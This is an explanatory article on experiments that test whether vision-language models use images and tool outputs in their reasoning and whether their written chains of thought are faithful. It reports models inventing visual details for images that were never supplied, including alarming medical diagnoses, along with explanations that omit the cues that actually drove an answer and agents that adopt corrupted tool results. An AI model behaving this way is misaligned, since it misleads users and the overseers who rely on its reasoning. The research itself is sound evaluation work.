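# Testing whether language models integrate non-verbal inputs into their verbal reasoning

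## What it means for a model to use an image, a shape or a tool result in its reasoning

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Current models accept photographs, charts, diagrams and scans alongside a written question, and many can also call tools, such as a web search, a calculator or a program that crops an image. Before the final answer, they usually produce written reasoning, known as a chain of thought, which often refers to what the image shows or what the tool returned. Experiments are needed to determine whether the answer depends on the image or tool result, and whether the written reasoning describes that dependence accurately, because the text can look much the same either way.

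One chart in ChartMuseum, a public collection of chart questions, shows activities as coloured bands along an age axis, with "Time Wasters" marked in red. The question asks which Time Waster lasts longest. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote that red marks the category and that the "Watching TV" band covers the widest span of ages, from early childhood into adulthood, and correctly answered "Watching TV". For *Chartographer* (2026), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues redrew the chart from different data so that another activity lasted longest, and asked again. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer, which was now wrong, in almost the same words. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also repeated their answers.

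Claude's and Gemini's descriptions differ even for the original chart. Claude's description gives the start of the television band as about age one or two and lists video games as the other main red activity. Gemini's gives the start as about age six and lists concerts. Both descriptions led to the right answer, although at least one of them is wrong.

Several different processes could lie behind GPT-5.4's first, correct response:

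- The model compared the lengths of the red bands and answered from the comparison.
- It read the labels and the colour key, which are printed text, and guessed the lengths.
- It went by the question alone, since television is a good bet for anyone who has never seen the chart.
- It had met the chart, or the question with its answer, during training.
- It settled on an answer from the image before writing a word, and the sentences that followed played no part.

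The model gave the same answer on the altered chart, which narrows the possible explanations and fits the training explanation well. But as Jiang and colleagues point out, the model could also have misread the new chart, because its overall shape is similar and the bands have no marked endpoints.

### How images and tool results reach the words

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* describes how language models usually process images. An image encoder turns the picture into a set of vectors that represent its patches. A connector, usually a single linear layer, maps these vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the mapped vectors, called image tokens, together with the text. In most current models, the image tokens come before the question. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) note in *Encoded but Unused* that image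 tokens placed there hold only information from the picture, whatever the question is, because a token can take in information only from tokens that precede it.

Tokens exchange information through attention. In each layer of the network, every token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The query of the newest token, $q_t$, meets the key $k_j$ of each token up to that point, and the closeness of the match sets a weight:

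$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The new token then receives the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j a_{tj} v_j$. If the weight on an image token is close to zero, the new token receives almost nothing directly from it in that computation. A layer runs many such computations in parallel, and a model has dozens of layers.

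Models write one token at a time, and the keys and values of earlier tokens stay fixed once computed. The software therefore stores them for each layer in the key-value cache. To produce each new token, the model reads from this cache, which holds entries for the image tokens, the question, any tool results and all the reasoning so far.

Visual information can reach an answer by more than one route. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A model correctly says that the only yellow star is in the lower left of a picture. The next question asks how many green objects that quadrant contains, and the first answer doesn't mention green. The model might get the colours directly from the cached image tokens, or from the tokens of the new question, which took in visual content when the model processed them. If the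 model first lists the objects with their colours, later tokens can draw on that list without attending to the image.

A tool result takes a different way in. The model writes a call message in a fixed format, a program outside the model runs, and the software places the output in the context. From then on the output consists of tokens with keys and values like any others. (A crop of a picture comes back as new image tokens.)

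A line of search results is classed as non-verbal here, even though it is text, because its content comes from outside the model. A model that works out 17 × 23 in written steps produces 391 from its own words, but if it uses a calculator, it receives 391 from outside, much as it receives the colour of a traffic light from a photograph. An experimenter can change the calculator's result or the photograph, leave the model's own words as they were, and see what happens to the answer.

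Tool use adds a complication that still images lack, because the model writes the tool call. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model with a zoom tool might reach its answer. It may answer directly from the original image and question, it may use the crop that the tool returns, or the mere presence of a zoom call may make it more confident in an earlier guess, whatever the crop shows.

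### Four claims that are easy to run together

"The model used the image" can mean that the information is present inside the model, that it changes the answer, that the model integrated it with other information, or that the written reasoning reports all this truthfully. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and each can be true when the next is false.

The weakest claim is that a fact from the input is present in the model's internal states. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict the fact from those states. Veikherman and colleagues used a related method for questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?". They took the image tokens that cover the object, converted their states into scores for vocabulary words at every layer, and trained a classifier on how well the right colour ranked against other colours. A second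 probe checked that the tokens encoded the object at all. Among the questions that the models got wrong, they estimated that evidence for the right answer was present in 84.4% of cases for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two small open models. After allowing for the probe's own mistakes, their lower bounds were 77.5% and 61.0%.

The word "unused" in their title is slightly too strong. When a model answers wrongly, the evidence did not decide its answer but may still have made the correct one more likely. The general point holds, and neuroscientists encountered it long before. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compares probing with brain imaging, which can map what a system encodes but cannot by itself establish that the system acts on it.

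A tool result is plainly present in the model's context, where anyone can read it, but it can still matter less than one would expect. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) compares two deletions from the record of DeepEyesV2, an agent that calls tools while it works on images. Deleting the returned results but keeping the call messages disrupted the agent less than deleting the calls but keeping the results. Another agent, Thyme, scored close to normal in both cases.

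Showing that an input influenced a model requires an intervention. The simplest is a counterfactual input, such as the redrawn chart, where an image or tool result is changed in one relevant respect so that the correct answer changes too. Researchers can also intervene inside the model, for instance with attention knockout, which blocks chosen tokens from reading the image tokens. A drop in accuracy is then good evidence that the blocked path mattered. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret because, as Osaka and colleagues warn, the visual content may have arrived by another path, such as the question tokens. An input that influences the model doesn't necessarily improve its answer. *ToolGate* (2026) reports 309 cases in which a model's provisional answer was right and the tool's output was wrong, and in 43 of them the model switched to a wrong answer after the call.

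A model integrates sources when it combines them to reach an answer that none of them gives alone, which is a stricter condition than a source influencing the answer. Researchers can test for this by splitting the necessary facts between sources, as Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) did with small logic puzzles in *Compose and Fuse*. Under one rule, a person who is friendly, purple and red is clean. The model gets one of the three facts from a diagram, one from a spoken sentence and one from text, and then picks one of four conclusions.

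Results for one model, Baichuan-Omni-1.5, show the difference between being influenced by an input and integrating it with others. When a diagram, speech and text each pointed to a different conclusion, the model chose the diagram's in 49.0% of cases, so the diagram influenced its answers. When the model had to combine facts from all three sources, it got 30.2% right, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 50.5% with all three facts in diagrams and 87.7% with all three in text. Averaged over four small open models, accuracy was 52.0% with the facts split across media, against 73.2% to 94.6% with the facts in a single medium. Phi-4 Multimodal was an exception, scoring only about a point lower with the facts split up than with all of them in diagrams.

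A low score on a combined task does not always mean that the model failed to integrate the image into its verbal reasoning. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed models a grid of eight cards with costs, weights, colours and compatibilities, and asked for three cards that satisfied every constraint. Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when it saw them one at a time, but only 19.75% of its selections from the full grid were valid. When it received the same facts as text, the figure rose only to 33.50%. Most of the difficulty evidently came from satisfying all the constraints at once, and an experimenter without the text version might have attributed all of it to the image.

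### Whether the text tells the truth about the process

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it satisfies a human reader and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. The last of the four claims is that the explanation is faithful. Even a careful reading of the explanation can establish only that it is plausible.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests faithfulness by erasing one object from a photograph. It measures how far the erasure shifts the probabilities of the possible answers and checks whether the model's explanation mentions the object. Faithful explanations would tend to mention the objects whose removal shifts the answer most. Across eight open models, when the reasoning was written before the answer, the correlation between shift and mention averaged 0.200 on one set of questions and 0.129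 on the other. These correlations are weak. Some explanations left out an object whose removal shifted the answer considerably, and others dwelt on objects that had little effect. The correlations were somewhat higher for explanations written after the answer, at 0.303 and 0.264.

Both sets of questions call for a picture and words together. One asks whether a written statement follows from a photograph, and the other draws on general knowledge about what the photograph shows. The models therefore seem to integrate the two but report it poorly. But the experiment did not establish for each question that neither source was enough alone, so its firm finding is only that there was influence the models did not report. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) similarly found that when they planted misleading cues, models rarely mentioned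 the subtle ones in images, compared with explicit ones in text. This was true even of models that specialise in reasoning.

Written reasoning can be wrong about the image or about the role the image played. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) test for the first kind of error in *Journey Before Destination*. They split the reasoning into steps that describe the image and steps that draw inferences, and have a separate model check each description against the image. They found that some reasoning with invented visual details still reached the right answer, while some with accurate descriptions reached a wrong one. Uppaal and colleagues explain that a model's internal features can produce an answer without going through the written steps.

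A check of this kind catches invented details, but it misses sentences that are true of the picture and had nothing to do with the answer. Detecting those again requires an intervention. For example, the phrase "let me check the image again" describes a process, so looking at the picture can't verify it. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) therefore appends a phrase of this sort to the model's reasoning and swaps the image for a different one at the same moment. A model that really re-examines the image should detect that its earlier description no longer fits.

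### Why the difference matters

People read a model's written reasoning to check its answer. A doctor looks for the finding that led to a diagnosis, and a scientist looks for the feature of a plot that led to a conclusion. If the reasoning does not depend on the evidence it cites, checking it gives readers unjustified confidence in the answer.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Such a description is called a mirage, and in isolation it reads like ordinary visual reasoning. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked to diagnose missing scans, heart tracings and skin photographs, its answers leaned towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. A patient whose upload failed without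 warning could therefore receive an alarming, well-argued report produced without any image. The problem is harder to spot when an image is present, because the output alone cannot show whether a model relied on the picture or on what such pictures usually show (*Mirage Probes*, 2026).

An agent's actions, as well as its words, can show whether it used a tool result. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports that three agents acted less often when one decisive record became unavailable, so the record did influence them. They still acted in about half of the episodes they completed. Agents also commonly make the opposite mistake of relying on evidence they should reject. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), 14 models adopted corrupted web-search results 68.0% of the time on average. They sometimes questioned a result in their reasoning, and even stated the correct answer, but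 adopted the result anyway. A supervisor who reads the reasoning but not the final line could therefore misunderstand what the agent did.

Interference tests, in which a second task competes with the first, come from a debate in psychology about whether people need language to combine separate kinds of knowledge, such as the shape of a room and the colour of one wall. Psychologists gave people a verbal task to do while solving problems that required combining such knowledge, and tested whether they could still combine it.

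## Choosing questions that one source alone cannot answer

Any test of whether a model uses images starts with asking it the same questions without them. The model's accuracy without the images is its blind baseline. If a model answers 70% of the questions correctly with the images and 50% without them, the images added 20 percentage points. The other 50 points are not evidence that the model used the images, though it may have used them and reached the same answers it would have guessed anyway. The same check works for a tool, by withholding its results and measuring how far the score falls.

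*Mirage Probes* compares the model's answers to each question with and without the image. This identifies cases where the model may have ignored the image but can't prove that it did.

### What models do when the image is missing

Ideally, a model asked about a picture it hasn't received would ask for it. To measure how often models fail to do this, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates and satellite views. They sent each question with no image and no hint that one was missing. GPT-5 then judged the responses, and any that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage. The average mirage rate on this test was over 60%.

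The invented details were specific and differed between models. Given the same question about a tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with textbook microscopic features. Gemini 3 Pro reported 98 people in a nonexistent crowd.

The wording around the question matters a great deal. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Models acknowledged that the image was missing more often in consumer chat interfaces than through programming interfaces, but this difference disappeared when a line was added saying that the message had one attachment.

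Training also affects the mirage rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes rewarding the model for admitting that it could not do a task, including tasks where an image was missing. On chart questions with every image removed, OpenAI classed 9% of responses from the reasoning version of GPT-5 as deceptive, against 87% for its predecessor, o3. The 9% and the Phantom-0 average can both be right because they come from different questions, prompts and graders, so it is unwise to quote a single mirage rate for a model.

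The automatic judge's accuracy is also in some doubt. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, gave the Phantom-0 judging instructions to a smaller model and compared its verdicts with human labels. The two agreed well when the picture was blank. When it was a real picture unrelated to the question, the judge counted too many mirages, often because it gave no credit to responses that described the picture actually shown. Phantom-0 supplies no picture, which is closer to the blank-picture case.

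### How much accuracy survives

A model that is given no image can invent one and still answer correctly. Asadi and colleagues tested four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six widely used benchmarks, three medical and three general, with and without the images or video frames. Without the visual input, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, with the medical ones towards the top of the range.

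Lucky guesses inflate these ratios. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 correctly without images, or 47.9%, against 76.0% with them, a ratio of 63%. Random guessing would score 25%. Above that baseline, the model scored about 23 points without images and 51 with them, which lowers the ratio to 45%. That is still high for a benchmark whose designers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

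A more extreme case comes from ReXVQA, a very large collection of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public questions and answers, without images. The original model came out about nine months before the benchmark. On the held-out test, the trained model beat every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

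The radiologists, unlike the model, had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source, so the result is weak evidence of relative medical skill. It does show that regularities in the wording and answers were enough for a top score. It also shows that a low blind baseline does not prove that a question set requires both sources, because a model trained on similar questions may find patterns that a model without that training misses.

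How the experimenter removes the image also changes the baseline. Test designers often tell the model that the image is gone and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image silently, using GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks, and accuracy was lower on all three when the model was asked to guess. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, silent removal gave the higher score in 23, the request to guess gave the higher score in 5, and the two methods tied in 2.

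Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two different modes, and that when it behaves as if an image were present, it picks up hidden patterns that it misses when deliberately guessing. But the added request to guess could also make the model more cautious or less inclined to work through the problem, and the comparison can't separate these explanations. Because an explicit request to guess can understate how much the model can answer from the text alone, it is safer to run both versions and keep the higher score. The rest of the prompt should stay the same in every run, because even naming the benchmark raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on the two sets where Asadi and colleagues tried it.

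Ahmed and colleagues repeated the exercise on 4,751 questions from ten domains with five models, some of them newer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Adding the image raised accuracy by between 0.012 and 0.773.

| Domain | Without image | With image | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
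| Infographics (InfographicVQA) | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Chest X-rays (VQA-RAD) | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Pathology images (PathVQA) | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Academic videos (Video-MMMU) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| College subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Expert medicine (MedXpertQA-MM) | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

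The results at the top of the table are easy to believe, since nobody can guess the total on an invoice. Those at the bottom are less certain. Ahmed and colleagues capped most responses at 128 tokens, which cut off long answers, and the 10% score on MMMU-Pro with images is below random guessing. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images, so its contribution to the average comes from a small subset. Images raised scores on MedXpertQA-MM by about one point here, but in the earlier experiment they raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 37.9% to 77.8%. The images in that benchmark evidently help a model that has enough tokens to reason about them.

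So a blind baseline applies only to the model, prompt and set of questions used to measure it. Newer models have replaced most of those tested here, and a tester has to measure the baseline again for each new model.

### Why training tolerates ignoring the image

Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation based on the standard training objective. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the correct answer. Training penalises the model by $-\log p(A \mid Q, V)$, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The lowest average penalty for a model that uses the image is $H(A \mid Q, V)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains once question and image are both known. For a model that ignores the image, the lowest average penalty is $H(A \mid Q)$. The difference is

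$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

which is the information the image adds about the answer for someone who already knows the question.

Suppose the wording of a set of yes-or-no questions makes "yes" right 95% of the time. A model that reads only the text and gives "yes" a 95% probability has an average loss of 0.29 bits per question, so perfect vision could reduce its loss by at most 0.29 bits. If the wording left the odds even, perfect vision would reduce the loss by a full bit. When most answers can be guessed from the text, a model that ignores the image is already close to the lowest possible loss, so training does little to make it use the image.

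This argument is about ideal models. It explains how a model could do well in training without using the image, but it doesn't establish whether any real model learned to do so. The same training objective rewards using the image wherever the text is uninformative, which fits the large gains on documents and signs.

The second part of the explanation is that ordinary training data hardly ever pair a question with a blank or mismatched picture, so training doesn't penalise a confident answer when the picture is missing or wrong. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then answers as if it had the most likely picture for the question. If published medical images mostly show disease, that would also explain why the diagnoses in mirages tend to be alarming.

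They tested the idea by retraining Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Before retraining, the model produced mirages on 44.7% of questions that came with a blank or wrong picture. Further training on ordinary image questions raised the rate to 96.4%. When they added blank and wrong pictures to the training set, with a refusal as the target answer, the rate fell to 6.1%, but the resulting model also refused 22.2% of questions that came with a good picture.

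The rise to 96.4% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training answers were typically about three tokens long, which left no room for doubts about the picture. Just telling the original model to answer directly raised its mirage rate to 89.9%. The fall to 6.1% is more convincing, particularly since training on blank pictures alone fixed the problem for blank pictures but left the mirage rate at 91.6% for wrong ones.

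### Filtering out the guessable questions

The obvious remedy is to throw out the questions that models can answer blind. Asadi and colleagues call their version B-Clean:

1. Run every candidate model on the whole benchmark with the images silently removed.
2. Discard each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. As an option, train a text-only model on the discarded questions and any public training set, and discard whatever it gets right as well.
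4. Run all the candidates, with images, on what remains.

They applied it, without the third step, to three benchmarks and three models. About three quarters of the questions went.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
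| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on the first two benchmarks, so the original rankings depended partly on how well each model could answer questions without images.

The surviving questions are no longer a fair sample, because the rule also discards good questions that a model happens to guess correctly. If three models guess at random on a flawless five-option question whose text gives nothing away, all three will miss it with probability $0.8^3$, or 51%, so the rule discards about half of all such questions. On MicroVQA it discarded 77%, which is more than luck explains, though luck could account for most of the loss. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule with five models. It discarded 86% of yes-or-no questions, where pure guessing would have discarded 97%, but only 17.5% of open-ended questions outside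 that format, where lucky guesses are rare. Most of the yes-or-no questions it removed may therefore have been harmless.

The remaining questions are also harder than average, because the filter keeps those on which the text led every model to a wrong answer or to none. On the filtered MicroVQA set, models given the images scored between 15% and 23%, while random guessing among five options gives 20%. It is unclear from these scores whether the models can barely interpret microscope images or the filter selected the questions with the most misleading wording.

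In practice, the text is usually informative. A radiologist reads the patient's history before looking at the scan, and a model should make good use of that history too. The full benchmark better predicts how often a model will be right on ordinary cases.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat a filtered score as a measure of visual ability. Asadi and colleagues themselves say that the scores support only comparisons among the models used for the filtering. The objection doesn't apply to the blind baseline, because a tester can keep every question and report accuracy with and without images. A test of integration, however, needs questions that can't be answered from either source alone, and these are easier to write than to find in an existing set.

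### Building a question that needs both sources

Suppose an image shows a red or blue disc, and a separate line of text gives a code, K or M. The question states that red goes with K and blue goes with M, and asks whether the disc and the code match.

| Disc in the image | Code in the text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Red | K | Yes |
| Red | M | No |
| Blue | K | No |
| Blue | M | Yes |

If the four cases are equally common, a model that knows only the colour or only the code has a 50% chance of answering correctly, while a model that knows both can work out the answer.

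A question such as "Is the disc red and the code K?" mentions both sources, but the answer is "no" in three cases out of four, so a model that always answers "no" scores 75% without using either source. Many natural questions have this weakness to some degree. In the matching version, "yes" and "no" are equally common for each colour and for each code.

Some leaks remain possible. The text mustn't hint at the colour, and the picture mustn't contain the code. It helps to reverse the rule in half of the questions, so that a model can't do well by learning that red and K belong together. The tester then runs the set three times, with both sources, with the image alone and with the code alone, and computes

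$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy with both} - \text{best single-source accuracy}}{1 - \text{best single-source accuracy}}.$$

For example, if a model's accuracy is 0.86 with both sources and 0.52 with the better source alone, its score is $(0.86 - 0.52)/(1 - 0.52) \approx 0.71$. Adding the second source removed 71% of the errors the model made with the better source alone. The score is 0 if the second source leaves accuracy unchanged, 1 if the model answers every question correctly with both sources, and negative if the second source lowers accuracy.

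Refusals can distort the result. A model may decline to answer when the image is missing, and if refusals count as errors, its single-source accuracy could drop to 0.20. With an accuracy of 0.86 on the full questions, the score would then be 0.83, inflated by the refusals. Random guessing on a balanced yes-or-no set averages 0.5, so the tester should never enter a lower single-source accuracy for such a set. The score also depends on sample size. With 400 questions in each run, the margin of error on a score of 0.71 is roughly 0.08 either way.

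A high score shows that the answers depended on both sources, but not how the model combined them. The model may have written "the disc is red" early on and solved the rest in words, or it may have matched the colour to the code before writing anything.

Coloured discs are also very different from medical scans, so the test may still be unrepresentative in another way. A model that combines two sources when it has to may still rely on the text alone when the text is usually right. To check for this, the tester can add a hint that is accurate for 90% of the discs, such as "most discs in this batch are red", and examine the questions where it is wrong. If the model reads those discs correctly without the hint but follows the hint when it is given, the model can integrate the two sources but doesn't always do so.

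### Separating failure to see from failure to combine

The model in the invented example still gets 14% of the questions wrong when given both sources. It might be bad at matching colours to codes, or it might misread the disc. To find out which, the tester asks for each fact separately, "What colour is the disc?" and "What is the code?", using the same images and texts. Each question goes in a new conversation so that the model can't refer to its earlier written answers.

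If the model reads the colour correctly with probability $p$ and the code with probability $q$, and its misreadings are independent, then flawless matching would give an accuracy of

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

The second term covers cases where two misreadings cancel out. With $p = 0.88$ and $q = 1$, the model can score at most 0.88, so if it scores 0.86, only two percentage points are left to attribute to failures to combine the sources. If $p$ were 0.99, the same score would leave 13 points.

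Perception errors are common enough to make this check essential. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, some in text alone and some with images. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. One prompt shows coffee mugs on a table and asks how many in the foreground have no steam.

That 73% is a share of the errors, not an error rate, and it depends on the mix of prompts and how Kelly and colleagues chose them. Each family of prompts started from one that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* notes that frontier models improved considerably on the set over the preceding six months. The five best models now answer 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but their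 average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same prompt.

One correct answer about the colour is therefore not enough in the disc test. A model may name the colour correctly in the separate check but misread the same disc later, and the tester would wrongly blame the combination step. Asking several times, in slightly different words, gives a usable estimate of $p$. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning before the answer helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. If longer reasoning raises the combined score but leaves the separate colour score unchanged, the model was probably losing points in the combination step.

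Even a simple visual question can contain several steps. Another prompt in the set shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Kelly and colleagues classify it as colour identification and meant every prompt to isolate a single ability, but a model could also fail by misreading a word or miscounting letters. A stricter check would ask for the words, then the third letters, then the colour of one named letter. *HumanSightBench* (2026) is a useful guide for writing such checks. Its 2,876 short-answer perception questions are of a kind people find easy, and they were written to resist shortcuts from text and general knowledge.

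The design needs one more run, in which the sentence "The disc is red" replaces the picture and everything else stays the same. If a model also has trouble with the disc question in words, as Gemma-3-27B did with the card-selection problems, the difficulty lies in the rule. If it succeeds in words and reliably names the colour in the picture when asked, but fails when it has to get the colour from the picture to answer the disc question, then it has failed to use what it sees in its reasoning.

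## Changing the image and checking whether the written reasoning follows

Removing the whole image measures how much of a model's score depends on it. Changing one detail can show which part of the image the answer depends on, and it gives the experimenter a known fact to look for in the written reasoning.

Suppose a dashcam photograph shows a red traffic light at an empty crossing, and the question is whether the car should stop. The test has five steps:

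1. Ask the question with the original photograph, and save the answer and the reasoning.
2. Edit the light to green and leave everything else alone.
3. Ask the same question, word for word, in a new conversation.
4. Record whether the answer changed.
5. Record separately whether the reasoning mentions the light, and in what colour. Whoever does this should not know the answers.

| | Reasoning reports the new detail | Reasoning does not report it |
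|---|---|---|
| **Answer changes** | The detail probably influenced the answer, and the text reports it. The text itself may still have played no part. | Either the detail influenced the answer and the text left it out, or the answer changed by chance or because of marks left by the edit. |
| **Answer stays the same** | The model registered the detail, but it did not decide the answer. | There is no sign that the detail had any effect. If the text still describes a red light, the model misread the picture or wrote what it expected to see. |

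A model can be right to keep its answer after the image changes. If a pedestrian were on the crossing, for example, the car should stop whatever the colour of the light. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. If the headlights are removed, the model should still answer "car", but its new explanation must not cite them. The experimenter therefore has to write down the correct answer for the edited picture before running the test.

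Ding and colleagues choose what to edit from the model's own explanation. One model said it recognised a racket by its strings. When the researchers replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and cited the strings again. Across six models and 300 pairs of images and questions, the answer was consistent with the picture after 58% to 71% of first edits, and the explanation after 46% to 62%. All six models did better on answers than on explanations. A failure here could still mean that the model misread the image, so it helps to also ask about the edited detail on its own ("What does the racket's surface look like?").

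Many edits weaken an answer without overturning it. Where the experimenter can read the model's probabilities, a better measure is the total variation distance between the answers to the original image, $p$, and to the edited one, $p'$:

$$\text{shift} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - p'_k|.$$

This measure is 0 if the edit changes nothing and 1 if all the probability moves to other answers. A count of changed answers would miss some of the shifts reported in *Seeing without Looking*. For photographs that contained the object in question, the average probability of "yes" was 0.93. It fell to 0.77 when black pixels covered the object and to 0.60 when an image editor replaced it with something else. Even after the replacement, "yes" was still the likelier answer in at least half of the cases.

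### How much would have changed anyway

Answers also change when nothing relevant has changed. The simplest control is to ask the original question about the original image many times and count how often the answer varies. A second is to run the image through the same editing software with an instruction to preserve everything, because the software also redraws parts of an image outside the requested edit.

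*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, the object-erasing experiment described earlier, includes this second control for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 500 photographs. When the model reasoned before answering, erasing an object changed 13.8% of its answers, and redrawing the picture with nothing erased changed 8.0%. When it answered first, the figures were 9.4% and 3.6%. Redrawing alone would probably account for about 40 of the 69 answers that changed in the reasoning condition. This matters for the top right cell of the table, where the reasoning may omit the erased object because the object had nothing to do with the change.

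The same experiment shows how a badly chosen score can hide the problem. Its simpler measure penalises a model only when the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the erased object. Average scores for reasoning written before the answer were 0.930 and 0.895 on the two question sets, but a model that never mentions any erased object would still score 0.862 if only 13.8% of its answers changed. The share of changed answers whose explanations mention the object is more informative. For Qwen3.5-9B, the published figures imply that this share is roughly 40%, if the 500 photographs are typical of the full set.

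A third control edits something irrelevant to the answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) swapped chest X-rays between patients. If the question is whether there is fluid around the lungs, for example, one swap brings in an X-ray from a patient for whom the correct answer is the opposite. The other swap, which serves as the control, brings in one from a patient for whom the answer is the same. A model that read X-rays perfectly would change every answer after the first swap and none after the second.

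| Model | Correct answers that changed, opposite finding | Correct answers that changed, same finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed with the image but hardly depended on the finding. Without the right-hand column, an experimenter might have concluded that Mistral had a weak ability to read X-rays.

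Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region where radiologists had marked the finding, and compared this with blacking out an equally large region elsewhere. Covering the marked region changed 33.5% of MedGemma's correct answers. Covering a patch of the same size in the far corner of the image changed 5.6%, but covering one in a comparable part of the chest, usually the mirror position on the other side, changed 15.3%. A control edit therefore has to match the real one in position as well as size. Corners of X-rays contain little that any model would use, so comparing against a corner patch makes the marked region look more important than it is.

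These models gave one-word answers, so the experiment provides no evidence about written reasoning. However, its controls are the most careful of the experiments described here and can serve as a pattern for tests that do examine it.

### Planting a misleading cue

An experimenter can also leave the evidence unchanged and add a cue that should not affect the answer, then check whether the model follows the cue and reports doing so. Balasubramanian and colleagues took 100 questions asking which of two objects, each in a coloured box, was closer to the camera. In the text, they added a hint, put asterisks round one option, or switched the order of the options. In the image, they wrote a hint, thickened one of the boxes, or reversed the positions of the objects. Each question had one version in which the cue favoured the right answer and another in which it favoured the wrong answer.

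Pairing the versions deals neatly with random variation, because chance changes go both ways. Let $a$ be the number of pairs where the model was right only with the helpful cue, and $b$ the number where it was right only with the misleading one. Balasubramanian and colleagues used McNemar's test,

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b},$$

and kept only the cues with a significant effect. If $a = 20$ and $b = 6$, for example, the statistic is 7.5, well above the usual threshold of 3.84.

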